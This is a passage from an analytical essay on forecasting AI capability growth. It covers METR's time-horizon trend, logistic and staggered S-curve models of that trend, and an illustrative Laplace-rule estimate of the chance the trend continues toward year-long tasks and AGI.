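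Their simple curve soon failed. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about two hours, implies a ceiling of around four. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their paper, reached about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimates for recent models, but not by enough to explain a threefold difference. Without a theory, people had predicted the end of the trend too early, just as others might have extended it too far.

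Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, in which a horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = c₁ · B · (1 + c₂ · R)

B is the ability a model gets from basic training, R is the ability added by training it to reason step by step, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. B and R each follow their own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The paper proves that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow rapidly for a long time, because each new technique drives growth as gains from the previous one slow, and that it levels off after the last. On this account, exponential progress continues only if researchers keep finding new techniques. That is a plausible reason to expect a slowdown, but the date depends on how often breakthroughs occur, which a theory of how networks train might not predict either.

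A forecaster can still estimate probabilities from a trend that might stop at any time. METR's horizon doubled about eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and about seven more doublings would bring it to a working year. If each doubling is treated as a trial with the same unknown chance of being the last, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 9/16, or 56 percent, chance that the trend continues through all seven. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of AGI within fifty years is 90 percent if the trend gets that far and 30 percent if it stops first. The overall chance is then 64 percent. If a forecaster doubts that year-long tasks would be enough and replaces the 90 percent with 50, the overall chance falls to 41 percent.

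Eight doublings in three years are weaker evidence than eight separate successes would be, because the same surge in spending drove all of them. If spending levels off around 2030, the record so far is of little help in predicting what happens next. A cautious forecaster should therefore put the chance of surviving all seven below 56 percent. But even if that chance were 20 percent, the total with the original inputs would still be 42 percent.
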